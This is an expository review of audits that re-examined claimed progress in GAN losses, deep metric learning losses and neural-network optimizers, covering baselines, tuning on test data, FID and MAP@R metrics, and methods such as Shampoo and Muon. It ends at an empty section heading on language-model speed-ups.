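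Even the weaker conclusion is questionable, because WGAN had a lower mean than the non-saturating GAN on all four data sets. The gap on MNIST is 0.1, well within the noise. The other three gaps are 5.0, 3.3 and 13.7. With 50 runs per model, their standard errors are all below 0.6, so chance differences between seeds cannot explain them. Luck in the search might explain them, because each mean describes one setting chosen from one search. WGAN was also harder to tune. In the narrow search, the ranges that suited Fashion-MNIST transferred well to other data for the non-saturating GAN but less well for WGAN. On this evidence, WGAN was somewhat better when it could be tuned on each data set, and the non-saturating GAN was a safer choice otherwise.

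Tuning mattered more than the choice of loss. With its recommended hyperparameters and the Adam optimizer, WGAN scored 97.9 on CelebA and 154.5 on CIFAR-10. Tuning lowered these scores to averages of 41.3 and 55.2. Both improvements are larger than the gap between the best and worst tuned GANs on the same data. A researcher who tuned only their own loss and ran its rivals with recommended settings could therefore have made almost any of these losses look best.

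The team also plotted the expected best FID against the tuning budget, using random draws from the 100 search runs. With fairly few tries, all the models reached similar best scores, and the results varied too much to rank the models with statistical significance. These curves track only the best run, so the best-of-many effect makes them weaker evidence that the models perform equally well than the retrained means would be.

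Because FID can't detect copying and merges quality and variety into one number, Lucic and colleagues added a test that measured the two separately. They trained the models on grey-scale pictures of triangles. Precision was the share of generated pictures close to a true triangle, which they found by adjusting a triangle's corners to match the picture as closely as possible. Recall was the share of unseen test triangles that the generator could closely reproduce from the best input $z$ they could find. Many models struggled to combine high precision with high recall even on this simple task. The non-saturating GAN and WGAN did well on both, while BEGAN and the VAE did poorly. BEGAN had come second on CelebA, so this test, too, changed the ranking.

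The audit has several weaknesses. It used one small architecture and low-resolution images, and the team acknowledged that differences might be larger with bigger networks. It also used test data to select results. Every five epochs (passes through the training data), the team computed FID against 10,000 test images, then kept the best value from each run and chose the hyperparameters by the same score. This probably gives the largest advantage to models whose quality fluctuates during training. The means in the table also exclude outlier runs, most of which collapsed or failed. This makes LSGAN look better, because it had such runs on MNIST and CelebA.

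### Larger networks and regularization

Largely the same team used deeper networks and images of up to 128 by 128 pixels in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2019). They compared the non-saturating, Wasserstein and least-squares losses, several ways of restraining the discriminator, and two architectures, varying one component at a time. They tried 24 combinations of hyperparameters from the literature and 240 more found by Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings.

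The most useful component was spectral normalization, which divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its largest singular value, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Like the gradient penalty, it limits how fast the discriminator's output can change, but it takes less computation. It improved image quality with both architectures and across the losses tested. In one comparison, the gradient penalty required trying at least six hyperparameter settings to bring FID below 100, while spectral normalization reached a better score with two. Batch normalization in the discriminator made results worse. For anyone with limited computing power, Kurach and colleagues recommend spectral normalization with the non-saturating loss, which dates from 2014 and still worked well in larger networks.

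That recommendation applies to the best runs, because the comparison of image quality covers only the top 5% of trained models, and none of the methods fully eliminated the instability. Kurach and colleagues also say the 2017 audit found "no statistically significant difference" between the newer models and the original non-saturating GAN, which is a stronger claim than the 2017 table supports.

### Thirty GANs in one code base

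The next large comparison covered entire GAN designs. Kang, Shin and Park (2022), in *StudioGAN*, built a software library with 30 GANs and trained them in a common environment. They first checked whether their versions matched the published scores, and some were far off. The original paper on BigGAN, a large GAN that generates images of a requested category, reported an FID of 14.73 on CIFAR-10. A later paper reported 7.27, and Kang and colleagues got 4.16. They suspect that hyperparameters and small implementation details explain the gap, but they could not isolate the cause. Anyone who compared a new method with the published 14.73 was using a very weak baseline. Other reimplementations did worse than the published versions. SAGAN, which adds attention layers, had a published FID of 18.28 on ImageNet, but the StudioGAN version got a much worse 51.82.

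Comparisons within the library give a better idea of where progress came from. On CIFAR-10, spectral normalization had an FID of 15.66 with a simple convolutional network and 9.51 with a residual network, whose shortcut connections make deep networks easier to train. On ImageNet, a change of scale alone nearly halved BigGAN's FID, from 16.36 with 256 images per training step to 8.35 with 2,048.

Data augmentation, which alters the images to keep the discriminator from memorizing them, also helped in some cases. One method, ADA, lowered the FID of StyleGAN2, a design known for realistic faces, from 3.78 to 2.31 on CIFAR-10. But another, APA, raised it to 4.04, and LeCam, a regularizer intended for small data sets, raised it to 4.65. The benchmark doesn't report how much these scores vary across seeds, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, the scores give little reason to add every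 published improvement to a good GAN.

No architecture was best on every dataset either. BigGAN beat StyleGAN2 on full ImageNet, scoring 20.57 against 33.40 (lower is better), but StyleGAN2 did better on animal faces. The ranking also depended on the network that extracted the image features used for scoring. Kang and colleagues found that BigGAN tended to score better with Inception, and StyleGAN2 with SwAV, a network trained without category labels.

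A model can also have a good FID while failing to generate the category of image requested. On a difficult subset of ImageNet, ContraGAN had a better FID than BigGAN (21.14 against 24.40), but Inception recognized ContraGAN's images as the requested category only 2.6% of the time, compared with 23.7% for BigGAN. FID compares the whole collection of generated images with the whole collection of real ones, so it does not penalize a realistic dog generated in response to a request for a cat.

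### Modernizing a GAN one step at a time

None of these comparisons shows how much a better loss could add to a modern network. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, come closer by rebuilding StyleGAN2 in stages. They call the result R3GAN. Its loss compares a generated image directly with a real one:

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{D(\hat{x}) - D(x)}\right)\right]$$

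The generator's loss is the same with the two images swapped. With an ordinary GAN loss, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake. Pairing each generated image with a real one makes this much less effective, which should discourage mode collapse. Huang and colleagues also penalize the squared length of the discriminator's gradient at both real and generated images. The target length is 0, rather than 1 as in WGAN-GP, because once the generated images match the real ones, a nonzero gradient would push the generator away from that match.

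The loss made a large difference in a test with 1,000 kinds of image. With a penalty at real images only, training diverged under both the ordinary loss and the paired one. Adding a penalty at generated images made training stable under both losses. The generator then produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds with the ordinary loss and all of them with the paired loss.

On image quality the loss contributed much less. Huang and colleagues removed StyleGAN2's special features, then added their changes one after another, training each version on 5 million images of faces:

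| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features | 12.46 |
| + new loss | 11.65 |
| + residual networks | 9.95 |
| + wider, more efficient layers | 7.05 |

The new loss accounts for 0.81 points of the 5.41-point improvement over the stripped version, and the new networks account for 4.60, or 85%. That split depends on the order of the changes, and no run in the series combines the new networks with the old loss. Huang and colleagues argue that the networks could be modernized only because the new loss had made training stable. If so, some of the 4.60 points are also due to the loss. The generator also grew from 18.9 to 23.1 million parameters, so part of the gain may come from size.

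After further tuning and longer training, R3GAN reached 2.75 on the same faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. This comparison is weaker evidence than the staged one because R3GAN's developers tuned their own model and took StyleGAN2's score from an earlier paper.

Across these studies, architecture and scale improved image quality the most, and normalization and some forms of augmentation also helped. The choice of loss mattered most for the stability of training and the variety of the images. A bad loss could ruin a model, but switching from one workable loss to another seldom helped as much as changing the architecture or scale.

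### GANs in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion and flow models, which turn noise into an image through many small steps, have replaced GANs as the leading approach to image generation. Kang and colleagues already described a rapid shift towards these and towards autoregressive models, which generate an image piece by piece. GANs' main remaining advantage was speed. On the same processor, StyleGAN-XL, a scaled-up GAN, produced an image in 0.04 seconds, while the diffusion model ADM took about 50 seconds. StyleGAN-XL also had the better FID (2.32 against 4.01), but Kang and colleagues judged ADM's images more plausible. StyleGAN-XL's discriminator uses a network pretrained on ImageNet, which can lower FID without making the images look better, because FID relies on Inception, which was trained on the same data.

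GANs have continued to improve. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) combined an approximate version of R3GAN's loss with transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, and trained on compressed images. The largest model reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, and larger versions consistently beat smaller ones. The gain again came from architecture and scale with a nearly unchanged loss, though the discriminator also learned to imitate features from a pretrained vision model. The best diffusion model in the paper's comparison scored 1.35, using 500 passes through its network per image compared with one for the GAN.

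Other methods can now also generate an image in one pass. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.29 on the same task without a discriminator. During training, the method moves generated images towards real ones, using a measure related to the Wasserstein distance, and trains a single network to reproduce the result in one step. If independent tests confirm that score, GANs have lost their lead in fast generation as well.

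These recent figures come from the methods' inventors, and they all depend on FID. Kurach and colleagues found that different ways of computing FID could change a score by more than 10%, and argued for comparing generated images with test images. *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (October 2026) still compares generated images with the ImageNet training set. The gap between FID scores of 1.29 and 1.35 is less than 5%, too small to rank two methods unless both scores were computed the same way.

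## Did deep metric learning improve between 2006 and 2019?

Deep metric learning trains a network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar images have embeddings close together. An image search can then return the pictures whose embeddings are nearest to the query's, and face verification can check whether the distance between two photographs' embeddings is below a threshold. The test categories usually don't appear in the training data, so the network has to learn a measure of similarity that also works for new bird species, car models or people. As with GANs, much of the competition between methods has been over the loss function.

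### The losses

The contrastive loss, from 2006, works on pairs of images:

$$L = [d_p - m_{pos}]_+ + [m_{neg} - d_n]_+$$

Here $d_p$ is the distance between two images of the same category, $d_n$ is the distance between two images of different categories, and $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Training pulls images of the same category together until their distance falls to $m_{pos}$ (often 0) and pushes images of different categories apart until their distance reaches $m_{neg}$. The thresholds are the same for all pairs, even though some categories look much more alike than others.

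The triplet loss avoids fixed thresholds by comparing two distances. It takes an anchor image, a positive from the same category and a negative from another:

$$L = [d_{ap} - d_{an} + m]_+$$

If the positive is at distance 0.50, the negative is at 0.55 and the margin $m$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.05. The loss is zero once the negative is at least 0.1 farther away than the positive. Many triplets soon satisfy the margin and contribute nothing, so researchers also developed mining methods, which select informative pairs or triplets from each batch (the images processed in one training step).

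Classification losses such as ArcFace instead learn a vector for each training category and train the network to match each image to its category's vector. ArcFace adds an angular margin, which makes the matching requirement stricter.

### How the published gains arose

According to Musgrave et al., many papers claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss. The usual score was Recall@1, the share of test images whose nearest neighbor belongs to the same category. Gains that large require very weak baselines. If a new loss scores 80% on Cars196, a collection of photographs of 196 car models, a 100% improvement means the contrastive loss scored 40%. That is lower than the 46.9% that BN-Inception, a network often used in this field, gets after ImageNet pretraining with no metric learning.

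Some of the low baseline scores seem to come from the 2016 paper that introduced the lifted structure loss. Its implementation of the older losses drew only $N/2$ pairs or $N/3$ triplets from a batch of $N$ images. A batch of 32 images, with four from each of eight categories, contains 496 pairs and 2,688 triplets (32 anchors, each with 3 positives and 28 negatives). The 2016 implementation would have used 16 of those pairs or about 10 of those triplets. It also set the triplet margin to 1, whereas Musgrave et al. put the best value at about 0.1. *STIR*, a 2023 image-retrieval system, used 0.15, within a customary range of 0.1 to 0.2. Most papers kept citing the low scores instead of reimplementing the baselines.

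Comparing methods built on different pretrained networks also exaggerated the gains. On CUB200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, Recall@1 before any metric training is 41.1% for GoogleNet, 48.7% for ResNet50 and 51.1% for BN-Inception. A widely cited 2017 paper claimed huge gains with ResNet50 over methods that had used GoogleNet, which started 7.6 points behind. Papers also varied the size of the embedding, and larger embeddings tend to score better. Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju (2019), in *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms*, list the settings of twelve published methods, whose embeddings ranged from 64 to 1,024 dimensions. They could reproduce the published results of one of these methods, the ranked list loss, but it performed much worse when they cut its embedding from 512 dimensions to 64 and removed some extra components.

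Some changes appeared only in the code. Most papers described simple random cropping of the training images, but the code for several recent ones used a more elaborate method that also varies the size and shape of each crop. The code for a 2019 paper froze the network's batch-normalization parameters, a step the paper did not mention. According to a comment in the code, this added two points on CUB200.

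In most papers, researchers also tuned hyperparameters on the test categories because they had no validation set. Many checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the highest one.

### A score that counts more than the nearest neighbor

Recall@1 depends only on the first result. Another common score, normalized mutual information, compares clusters of embeddings with the true categories, but it can be high even for a poor model when there are many categories. For example, Musgrave et al. measured 81.2 out of 100 for a GoogleNet with random weights on Stanford Online Products (SOP), a collection of about 120,000 pictures of 22,634 products.

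They proposed mean average precision at R (MAP@R) instead. For each query, $R$ is the number of other images in its category. The score looks at the $R$ nearest neighbors:

$$\text{MAP@R} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i)$$

$P(i)$ is the share of correct images among the first $i$ neighbors if the $i$-th neighbor is correct, and zero otherwise. The final score is the average over all queries.

Suppose $R = 4$ and two of the four nearest neighbors are correct. If they are the first and second, MAP@R is $(1 + 1)/4 = 0.50$. If they are the first and third, it is $(1 + 2/3)/4 \approx 0.42$. Recall@1 is 100% in both cases. If they are the second and fourth, MAP@R is $(1/2 + 2/4)/4 = 0.25$ and Recall@1 is 0%, even though two of the four are still correct. MAP@R also fluctuated less than Recall@1 during training, which makes it easier to choose when to stop training.

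### The 2020 audit

Musgrave et al. tested 13 losses, one of them both with and without its own mining method, on CUB200, Cars196 and SOP. They always used the same pretrained BN-Inception network, the same image cropping, a batch size of 32 and 128-dimensional embeddings. They split the first half of the categories into four parts and trained four models for each hyperparameter setting, each with a different part held out for validation. They used Bayesian optimization to search 50 settings, training 200 models per method and dataset. They reserved the second half of the categories for the final test. For that test, they ran the training ten times with the best setting, concatenated the four models' embeddings from each run into one 512-dimensional embedding, and averaged the scores across runs.

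The table gives Recall@1 for the joined embeddings of most of the methods, with MAP@R in brackets. (The original tables call Recall@1 "Precision@1".)

| Loss | Year | Type | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | – | – | 51.05 (14.21) | 46.89 (5.91) | 50.71 (23.44) |
| Contrastive | 2006 | pairs | 68.13 (26.53) | 81.78 (24.89) | 73.12 (44.39) |
| Triplet | 2006 | triplets | 64.24 (23.69) | 79.13 (23.02) | 72.65 (43.37) |
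| Margin | 2017 | pairs | 63.60 (23.09) | 81.16 (24.21) | 70.99 (41.82) |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | classification | 65.69 (24.21) | 83.56 (25.38) | 75.89 (47.22) |
| Normalized softmax | 2017 | classification | 65.65 (25.25) | 83.16 (26.00) | 75.67 (47.13) |
| CosFace | 2018 | classification | 67.32 (26.70) | 85.52 (27.57) | 75.79 (46.92) |
| ArcFace | 2019 | classification | 67.50 (26.45) | 85.44 (27.22) | 76.20 (47.41) |
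| FastAP | 2019 | whole batch | 63.17 (23.53) | 78.45 (23.14) | 72.59 (43.57) |
| MultiSimilarity | 2019 | pairs | 65.04 (24.70) | 85.14 (28.07) | 74.50 (45.79) |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | classification | 67.27 (26.51) | 84.49 (27.08) | 76.12 (47.35) |

On CUB200, the contrastive loss has the highest mean Recall@1, thirteen years after its introduction. CosFace is slightly ahead on MAP@R, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. On Cars196, CosFace beats the contrastive loss by 3.7 points in Recall@1. This 4.6% relative gain is much smaller than the published claims, but it means about a fifth fewer errors. The gap on Cars196 is wider in MAP@R, where MultiSimilarity is 13% ahead of the contrastive loss. On SOP, ArcFace leads the contrastive loss by 4% in Recall@1 and 7% in MAP@R.

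All five classification losses beat the contrastive loss in Recall@1 on both Cars196 and SOP, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. Of the newer losses that compare images directly, only MultiSimilarity did so, with or without its miner. Part of the classification losses' advantage may come from how the batches were built. Their batches contained one image from each of 32 categories. The other losses need images that share a category, so their batches contained four images from each of eight categories. The confidence intervals also don't account for luck in tuning.

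Musgrave et al. conclude that the newest losses perform "marginally better than, and sometimes on par with, classic methods". Some later accounts go further, such as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which says that "no real progress can be seen". The Cars196 and SOP scores contradict that claim. Still, choosing a better loss added much less than doing metric learning at all. On Cars196, the contrastive loss raised Recall@1 by 34.9 points over pretraining, and the best newer loss added another 3.7.

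### What the protocol left out

Musgrave et al. tuned each loss's hyperparameters by Bayesian search but fixed the network's learning rate at $10^{-6}$. For losses with their own weights, such as ArcFace, they also tuned a separate learning rate for those weights. A loss that works best with a different network learning rate would be at a disadvantage, and readers cannot tell from the published scores which losses, if any, this affected.

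Batch size affected at least one method's ranking. FastAP optimizes average precision within each batch, and a batch of 32 contains few examples to rank. At that size it came last on CUB200, but with a batch size of 256 it performed about as well as the other methods. The rest of the CUB200 results stayed roughly the same.

The choice of network can change how a method ranks. When Fehérvári and colleagues replaced BN-Inception with ResNet50, the margin loss method's score on CUB200 rose from 51.3% to 59.6%, moving it from ninth to second among twelve methods. The margin loss did poorly in the 2020 audit, which used only BN-Inception.

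The three benchmarks also share a limitation that retraining cannot fix. Milbich, Roth and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning* that the usual protocols use a single fixed split between training and test categories. A loss might score highest on Cars196 partly because it suits the 98 car models in its test set.

These objections weaken the claim that the losses are interchangeable more than they weaken the criticism of the published gains. A different learning rate or network might reveal larger differences between losses, but it would not justify comparisons with baselines that drew about ten triplets from a batch of 32.

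### Two other audits

Two further teams re-ran metric-learning methods at about the same time. Fehérvári and colleagues tested twelve methods with a batch size of 120 and embeddings of 64 numbers, choosing hyperparameters by grid search, which tries combinations from a fixed list. The contrastive loss was not among them. On Cars196 with BN-Inception, several older methods did much better than their published scores and some newer ones did worse:

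| Method | Published Recall@1 | Re-run Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted structure | 49.20 | 65.29 |
| Triplet with semi-hard mining | 51.54 | 60.94 |
| Structured clustering | 58.10 | 73.26 |
| N-pairs | 71.12 | 71.18 |
| Ranked list loss | 74.00 | 69.83 |
| Proxy-softmax | 81.70 | 76.98 |
| DREML (an ensemble) | 84.20 | 75.93 |

The gap between the best and worst of the eleven methods with published scores fell from 35 points to 16. There is still a clear ranking, and Fehérvári and colleagues call further comparisons against the semi-hard triplet loss "obsolete and unnecessary". Proxy-softmax, a classification loss, came first in retrieval on all three datasets. Its embeddings had 2,048 bits, which use as much storage as 64 ordinary 32-bit numbers but may differ from them in other ways.

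In *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (2020), Roth, Milbich and colleagues compared 14 losses and four mining methods. They used ResNet50 with 128-dimensional embeddings, kept the learning rate fixed and averaged five runs. For each loss, they ran a small grid search around the values its inventors proposed. They found performance "saturates across methods", particularly on CUB200 and Cars196. The differences were larger on SOP, with 73.2% for the contrastive loss and 78.4% for the better of two versions of the margin loss.

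Their results for the triplet loss help to explain where progress did occur. With the formula unchanged, they varied only the way of choosing triplets:

| Version | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet, random choice | 58.48 | 70.63 | 67.86 |
| Triplet, semi-hard mining | 60.09 | 72.51 | 73.61 |
| Triplet, distance-weighted mining | 62.87 | 79.13 | 77.39 |
| Margin loss, distance-weighted mining | 63.09 | 79.86 | 78.43 |

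Distance-weighted mining picks negatives at a wide range of distances from the anchor. It first appeared in the same 2017 paper as the margin loss, so readers could easily have credited the loss with the improvement. In this comparison, the mining added 8.5 points on Cars196, and switching from the triplet loss to the margin loss added 0.7. The other version of the margin loss, with a different initial threshold, did slightly worse than the triplet loss there.

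This may also explain the biggest disagreement between the audits. On SOP, the margin loss did worse than the contrastive loss in the 2020 audit by Musgrave et al., but clearly better in the tests by Roth and colleagues. Musgrave et al. used a special miner only with MultiSimilarity, so they tested the margin loss without its original sampling method. This is the right way to judge the formula, but it understates the performance of the complete method. The audits also used different networks, so mining may account for only part of the disagreement.

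All three teams found smaller differences than the literature had reported. They disagree about how much remains, and tuning may be one reason. Musgrave et al. say that neither of the other teams addressed tuning on the test set, and that their own more thorough search significantly reduced the differences between losses. But the teams also used different networks, batch sizes and embedding sizes, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of tuning.

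Roth and colleagues also proposed their own method. It occasionally swaps the positive and negative images during training, which keeps the network from discarding features that might distinguish new categories. On Cars196 it raised the contrastive loss's score from 75.8% to 81.1%, a larger gain than most changes of loss achieved. They had a stake in this result that they did not have in their comparison of older losses.

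### The verdict since 2020

Some researchers adopted the stricter protocol. *Mean Field Theory in Deep Metric Learning* (2023) evaluates its new losses with both the 2020 protocol and the traditional one, and emphasizes MAP@R. *Generalized Sum Pooling for Metric Learning* (2023) also follows recent procedures for fair evaluation. It trains three models on each of four training splits, then averages the scores of all 81 combinations of one model per split. These scores are not fully independent, because they come from only 12 models.

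*Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) reports that most papers in the field still tune on the test set, and it lists results with and without a validation set separately. Its new loss scored 72.5% on CUB200, compared with 66.3% for ProxyNCA++, the most similar earlier method. A plain softmax loss based on ordinary distances already reached 69.4%, so the new "warping" accounts for only half of the 6.2-point gain.

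A new loss can apparently still outperform others under strict conditions. *Potential Field Based Deep Metric Learning* (2024) claims the best scores on Cars196 under the 2020 protocol, which it calls "constrained" because the optimization settings are fixed. The loss's inventors reported this result themselves, so it still needs an independent test.

However, the protocol cannot accommodate every new idea. In *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning*, Patel, Tolias and Matas (2024) train directly on an approximation of recall. Recall changes in jumps as images move up and down the ranking, which gives training no slope to follow, so they replace each jump with a smooth curve. Their loss needs large batches, usually of 4,000 images, to approximate a search through the whole dataset. They chose hyperparameters on held-out training categories and retrained the closest rival, Smooth-AP,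 with their own code. Their loss consistently scored higher, but they usually trained Smooth-AP with its original batch size of 384. The comparison is most even on Cars196, where they trained their loss with a batch size of 392.

In the broader comparison by Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), *Variance & Greediness*, none of the seven losses was best overall. The contrastive loss led on CUB200 with 51.4%, while the newer, related supervised contrastive loss led on Cars196 with 42.9%. ArcFace, which was among the best losses in the 2020 audit, reached only 13.0% on Cars196. Its embeddings had nearly collapsed to a single point on several datasets, which suggests an unsuitable setting or a faulty implementation more than a bad loss. Zeng and colleagues used mostly default settings and kept the pretrained network frozen, and their training and test images appear to share categories. Their study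 is therefore weak evidence about which loss is best, but ArcFace's collapse is a good example of how an audit can go wrong without careful tuning.

New variants continue to appear. *Combined Hyperbolic and Euclidean Soft Triple Loss* (2025) applies the idea behind SoftTriple in hyperbolic and Euclidean space at once. It has a separate margin for each space and considers four values for each margin, which gives 16 combinations for the margins alone.

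The evidence still supports a modest gain from better losses between 2006 and 2019, mainly on cars and products, and a larger gain from better ways of choosing training examples. Larger networks and better pretraining have since raised scores much further. Patel and colleagues used both to reach a Recall@1 of 97.2% on Cars196 and 90.8% on SOP. Future losses can improve the Cars196 score by less than three points, so researchers will need harder benchmarks to distinguish between them.

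## Does any optimizer beat a well-tuned Adam?

An optimizer uses gradients to update a network's weights. A better optimizer reaches the same loss in fewer steps, or a lower loss in the same number of steps, so even a 10% improvement would save a lot of money when training a large language model.

SGD with momentum steps along a running sum of past gradients, while Adam divides their running average, $m$, by the square root of the running average of their squares, $s$. Language-model developers mostly use a version called AdamW, which adds one more term:

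$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{s_{t+1}} + \epsilon} - \eta \lambda\, \theta_t$$

The last term is the weight decay, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Suppose one weight always has a gradient of 10 and another always has a gradient of 0.01. Momentum moves the first weight 1,000 times as far as the second. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. The result is 1 for both weights, so both move by $\eta$ at each step. A single learning rate can therefore suit weights with very different gradients. Many later optimizers change details of Adam's formula but still treat each weight separately.

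### Fifteen optimizers on eight problems

Schmidt and colleagues tested fifteen optimizers on eight problems to see whether newer ones had improved on SGD and Adam. The problems were an artificial mathematical function, two variational autoencoders, four image classifiers and a recurrent network that predicts the next character of *War and Peace*. They ran each optimizer with four learning-rate schedules: a constant rate, a smooth decay, a decay with periodic restarts, and a trapezoid that rises, stays level and falls. Across four tuning budgets, this took 53,760 training runs, or 112 for each combination of optimizer, problem and schedule.

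No optimizer won on all the problems, and methods with top scores on one could do badly on another. Nesterov momentum often beat Adam on image classification, and RMSProp, an older relative of Adam, did best on *War and Peace*. Adam remained competitive, and none of the newer methods beat it significantly and consistently.

Tuning helped modestly. With a constant learning rate, the budget of 50 runs improved the median score by about 3.4% over the default settings. The largest budget with the trapezoidal schedule improved it by about 5.2%. Individual results varied widely around these medians, and some optimizers hardly improved.

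Trying several optimizers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning one. For example, when Schmidt and colleagues took the better of untuned Adam and untuned AdaBound (a variant that limits the size of Adam's steps), its score usually fell within the range of the tuned optimizers, except on the two autoencoders. If switching update rules has about the same effect as trying other hyperparameters, a small gain from a new rule is hard to distinguish from a gain due to tuning.

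These results mainly cover first-order methods, which use gradients but don't estimate how the gradients change as the weights move. Schmidt and colleagues tested no problem as large as ImageNet and no transformers, and they warn that their conclusions may not hold for such models. They also fixed the batch size and the $L_2$ regularization (a penalty on large weights) for each problem.

They ranked optimizers by their final result on test data after a fixed number of passes through the training data (between 50 and 350), so an optimizer that reached the same accuracy in half the time would not have ranked higher.

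### Measuring the time to reach a target

AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures training speed directly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced it and argued that progress on training methods had stalled because there was no convincing way to compare them. Each of its eight tasks has a fixed network, a target score on validation data and a time limit. An optimizer's score is the time it needs to reach the target on a specified set of eight graphics processors. The tasks include ImageNet classification with a vision transformer and translation with a transformer, which fill two of the gaps in the 2021 study.

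*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. In the main contest, each team had to supply one hyperparameter search space for all the tasks. The organizers drew five settings from it and counted only the fastest run. They did this five times with different seeds and used the median.

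These rules treat the search space as part of the method, much as Prabhu Teja S and colleagues had proposed, so an optimizer that works only after someone adjusts its search ranges for each problem will do badly. To discourage teams from fitting their entries to the eight known tasks, the organizers also tested entries on modified versions of some tasks, with changes such as a different activation function.

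An entry based on Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, won the main contest. The baseline was NAdamW, which combines AdamW with Nesterov momentum, and the organizers had tuned it for the same rules. The table gives the time each method needed as a share of the time limit:

| Task | NAdamW baseline | Shampoo entry | Fastest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
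| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, residual network | not reached | not reached | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Speech recognition, Conformer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Speech recognition, DeepSpeech | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Translation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Kasimbeg and colleagues report an average speed-up of about 28% for Shampoo over the baseline. The times in the table show that training time fell by 28%, making Shampoo about 1.4 times as fast. The calculation treats both failures on the residual network as finishing exactly at the time limit.

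Shampoo won because it was consistently fast, although it was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks. On translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. When the organizers removed one task at a time from the scoring, the winners changed in only one case, so the result doesn't depend much on any one task.

In the second contest, entries had to work without tuning for individual tasks. The winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, does not need a decreasing learning-rate schedule. It was about 8% faster than that contest's baseline, which no other entry beat. It was also about 10% faster than the tuned NAdamW baseline from the main contest on the seven tasks that both could finish. Not having to tune anything may matter more to many users than the extra speed.

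The entries used two software libraries, PyTorch and JAX, and without modern features their speeds on the same task could differ by as much as 60%. One recurrent network initially ran twice as fast in PyTorch because of a special routine. The organizers spent a lot of effort removing such gaps, which were larger than the improvement they were trying to measure.

### How Shampoo and Muon work

The weights of a typical layer form a matrix $W$, which the network multiplies by the layer's input. Adam treats the entries of this matrix as a long list of unrelated numbers. Shampoo uses the matrix structure. If $G$ is the gradient, arranged as a matrix of the same shape as $W$, Shampoo keeps a running average $L$ of $GG^\top$ and another, $R$, of $G^\top G$. These record how the rows and the columns of the gradient vary together. The update is

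$$\Delta W = -\eta\, L^{-1/4}\, G\, R^{-1/4}$$

(This leaves out small constants that keep the calculation stable.)

The singular value decomposition helps to show what this does. It writes any matrix as $G = U \Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, which give the strength of the matrix in each direction. Suppose that Shampoo used only the latest gradient instead of running averages. Then $L = GG^\top = U\Sigma^2U^\top$, so $L^{-1/4} = U\Sigma^{-1/2}U^\top$, and in the same way $R^{-1/4} = V\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top$. The update becomes

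$$-\eta\, U\, \Sigma^{-1/2}\, \Sigma\, \Sigma^{-1/2}\, V^\top = -\eta\, U V^\top$$

All the singular values are now 1, so the step moves equally far in every singular direction. In an ordinary gradient step, a few strong directions often dominate.

Calculating the roots of $L$ and $R$ takes a lot of compute, which grows with the cube of the layer's width, so practical versions split large matrices into blocks. A related method, SOAP, uses $L$ and $R$ to choose new coordinates for the gradient, runs Adam in those coordinates and converts the result back.

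Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, approximates $UV^\top$ directly without storing $L$ or $R$. For each hidden weight matrix, it works as follows:

1. Combine the latest gradient with past gradients, as in Nesterov momentum, to get a matrix $M$.
2. Divide $M$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1. Call the result $X_0$.
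3. Apply this formula five times:
$$X_{k+1} = aX_k + b\,(X_kX_k^\top)X_k + c\,(X_kX_k^\top)^2X_k$$
with $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$.
4. Subtract $\eta X_5$ from the weights. Newer versions also apply weight decay and rescale the step.

The third step keeps the directions $U$ and $V$ and changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $a\sigma + b\sigma^3 + c\sigma^5$. Suppose $M$ has singular values of 10 and 1. After the division they are 0.995 and 0.0995. Over the five rounds, the smaller one goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.10 and 0.71, while the larger one ends at 0.70, so the tenfold difference almost disappears. The values don't settle at exactly 1, but making them equal matters more here than their exact size, which the learning rate can correct.

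The formula uses only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Muon also stores one running quantity per weight, where Adam stores two. The usual implementation of Muon still applies AdamW to the embeddings, the output layer and the parameters that aren't matrices.

### Claimed and measured speed-ups in language models

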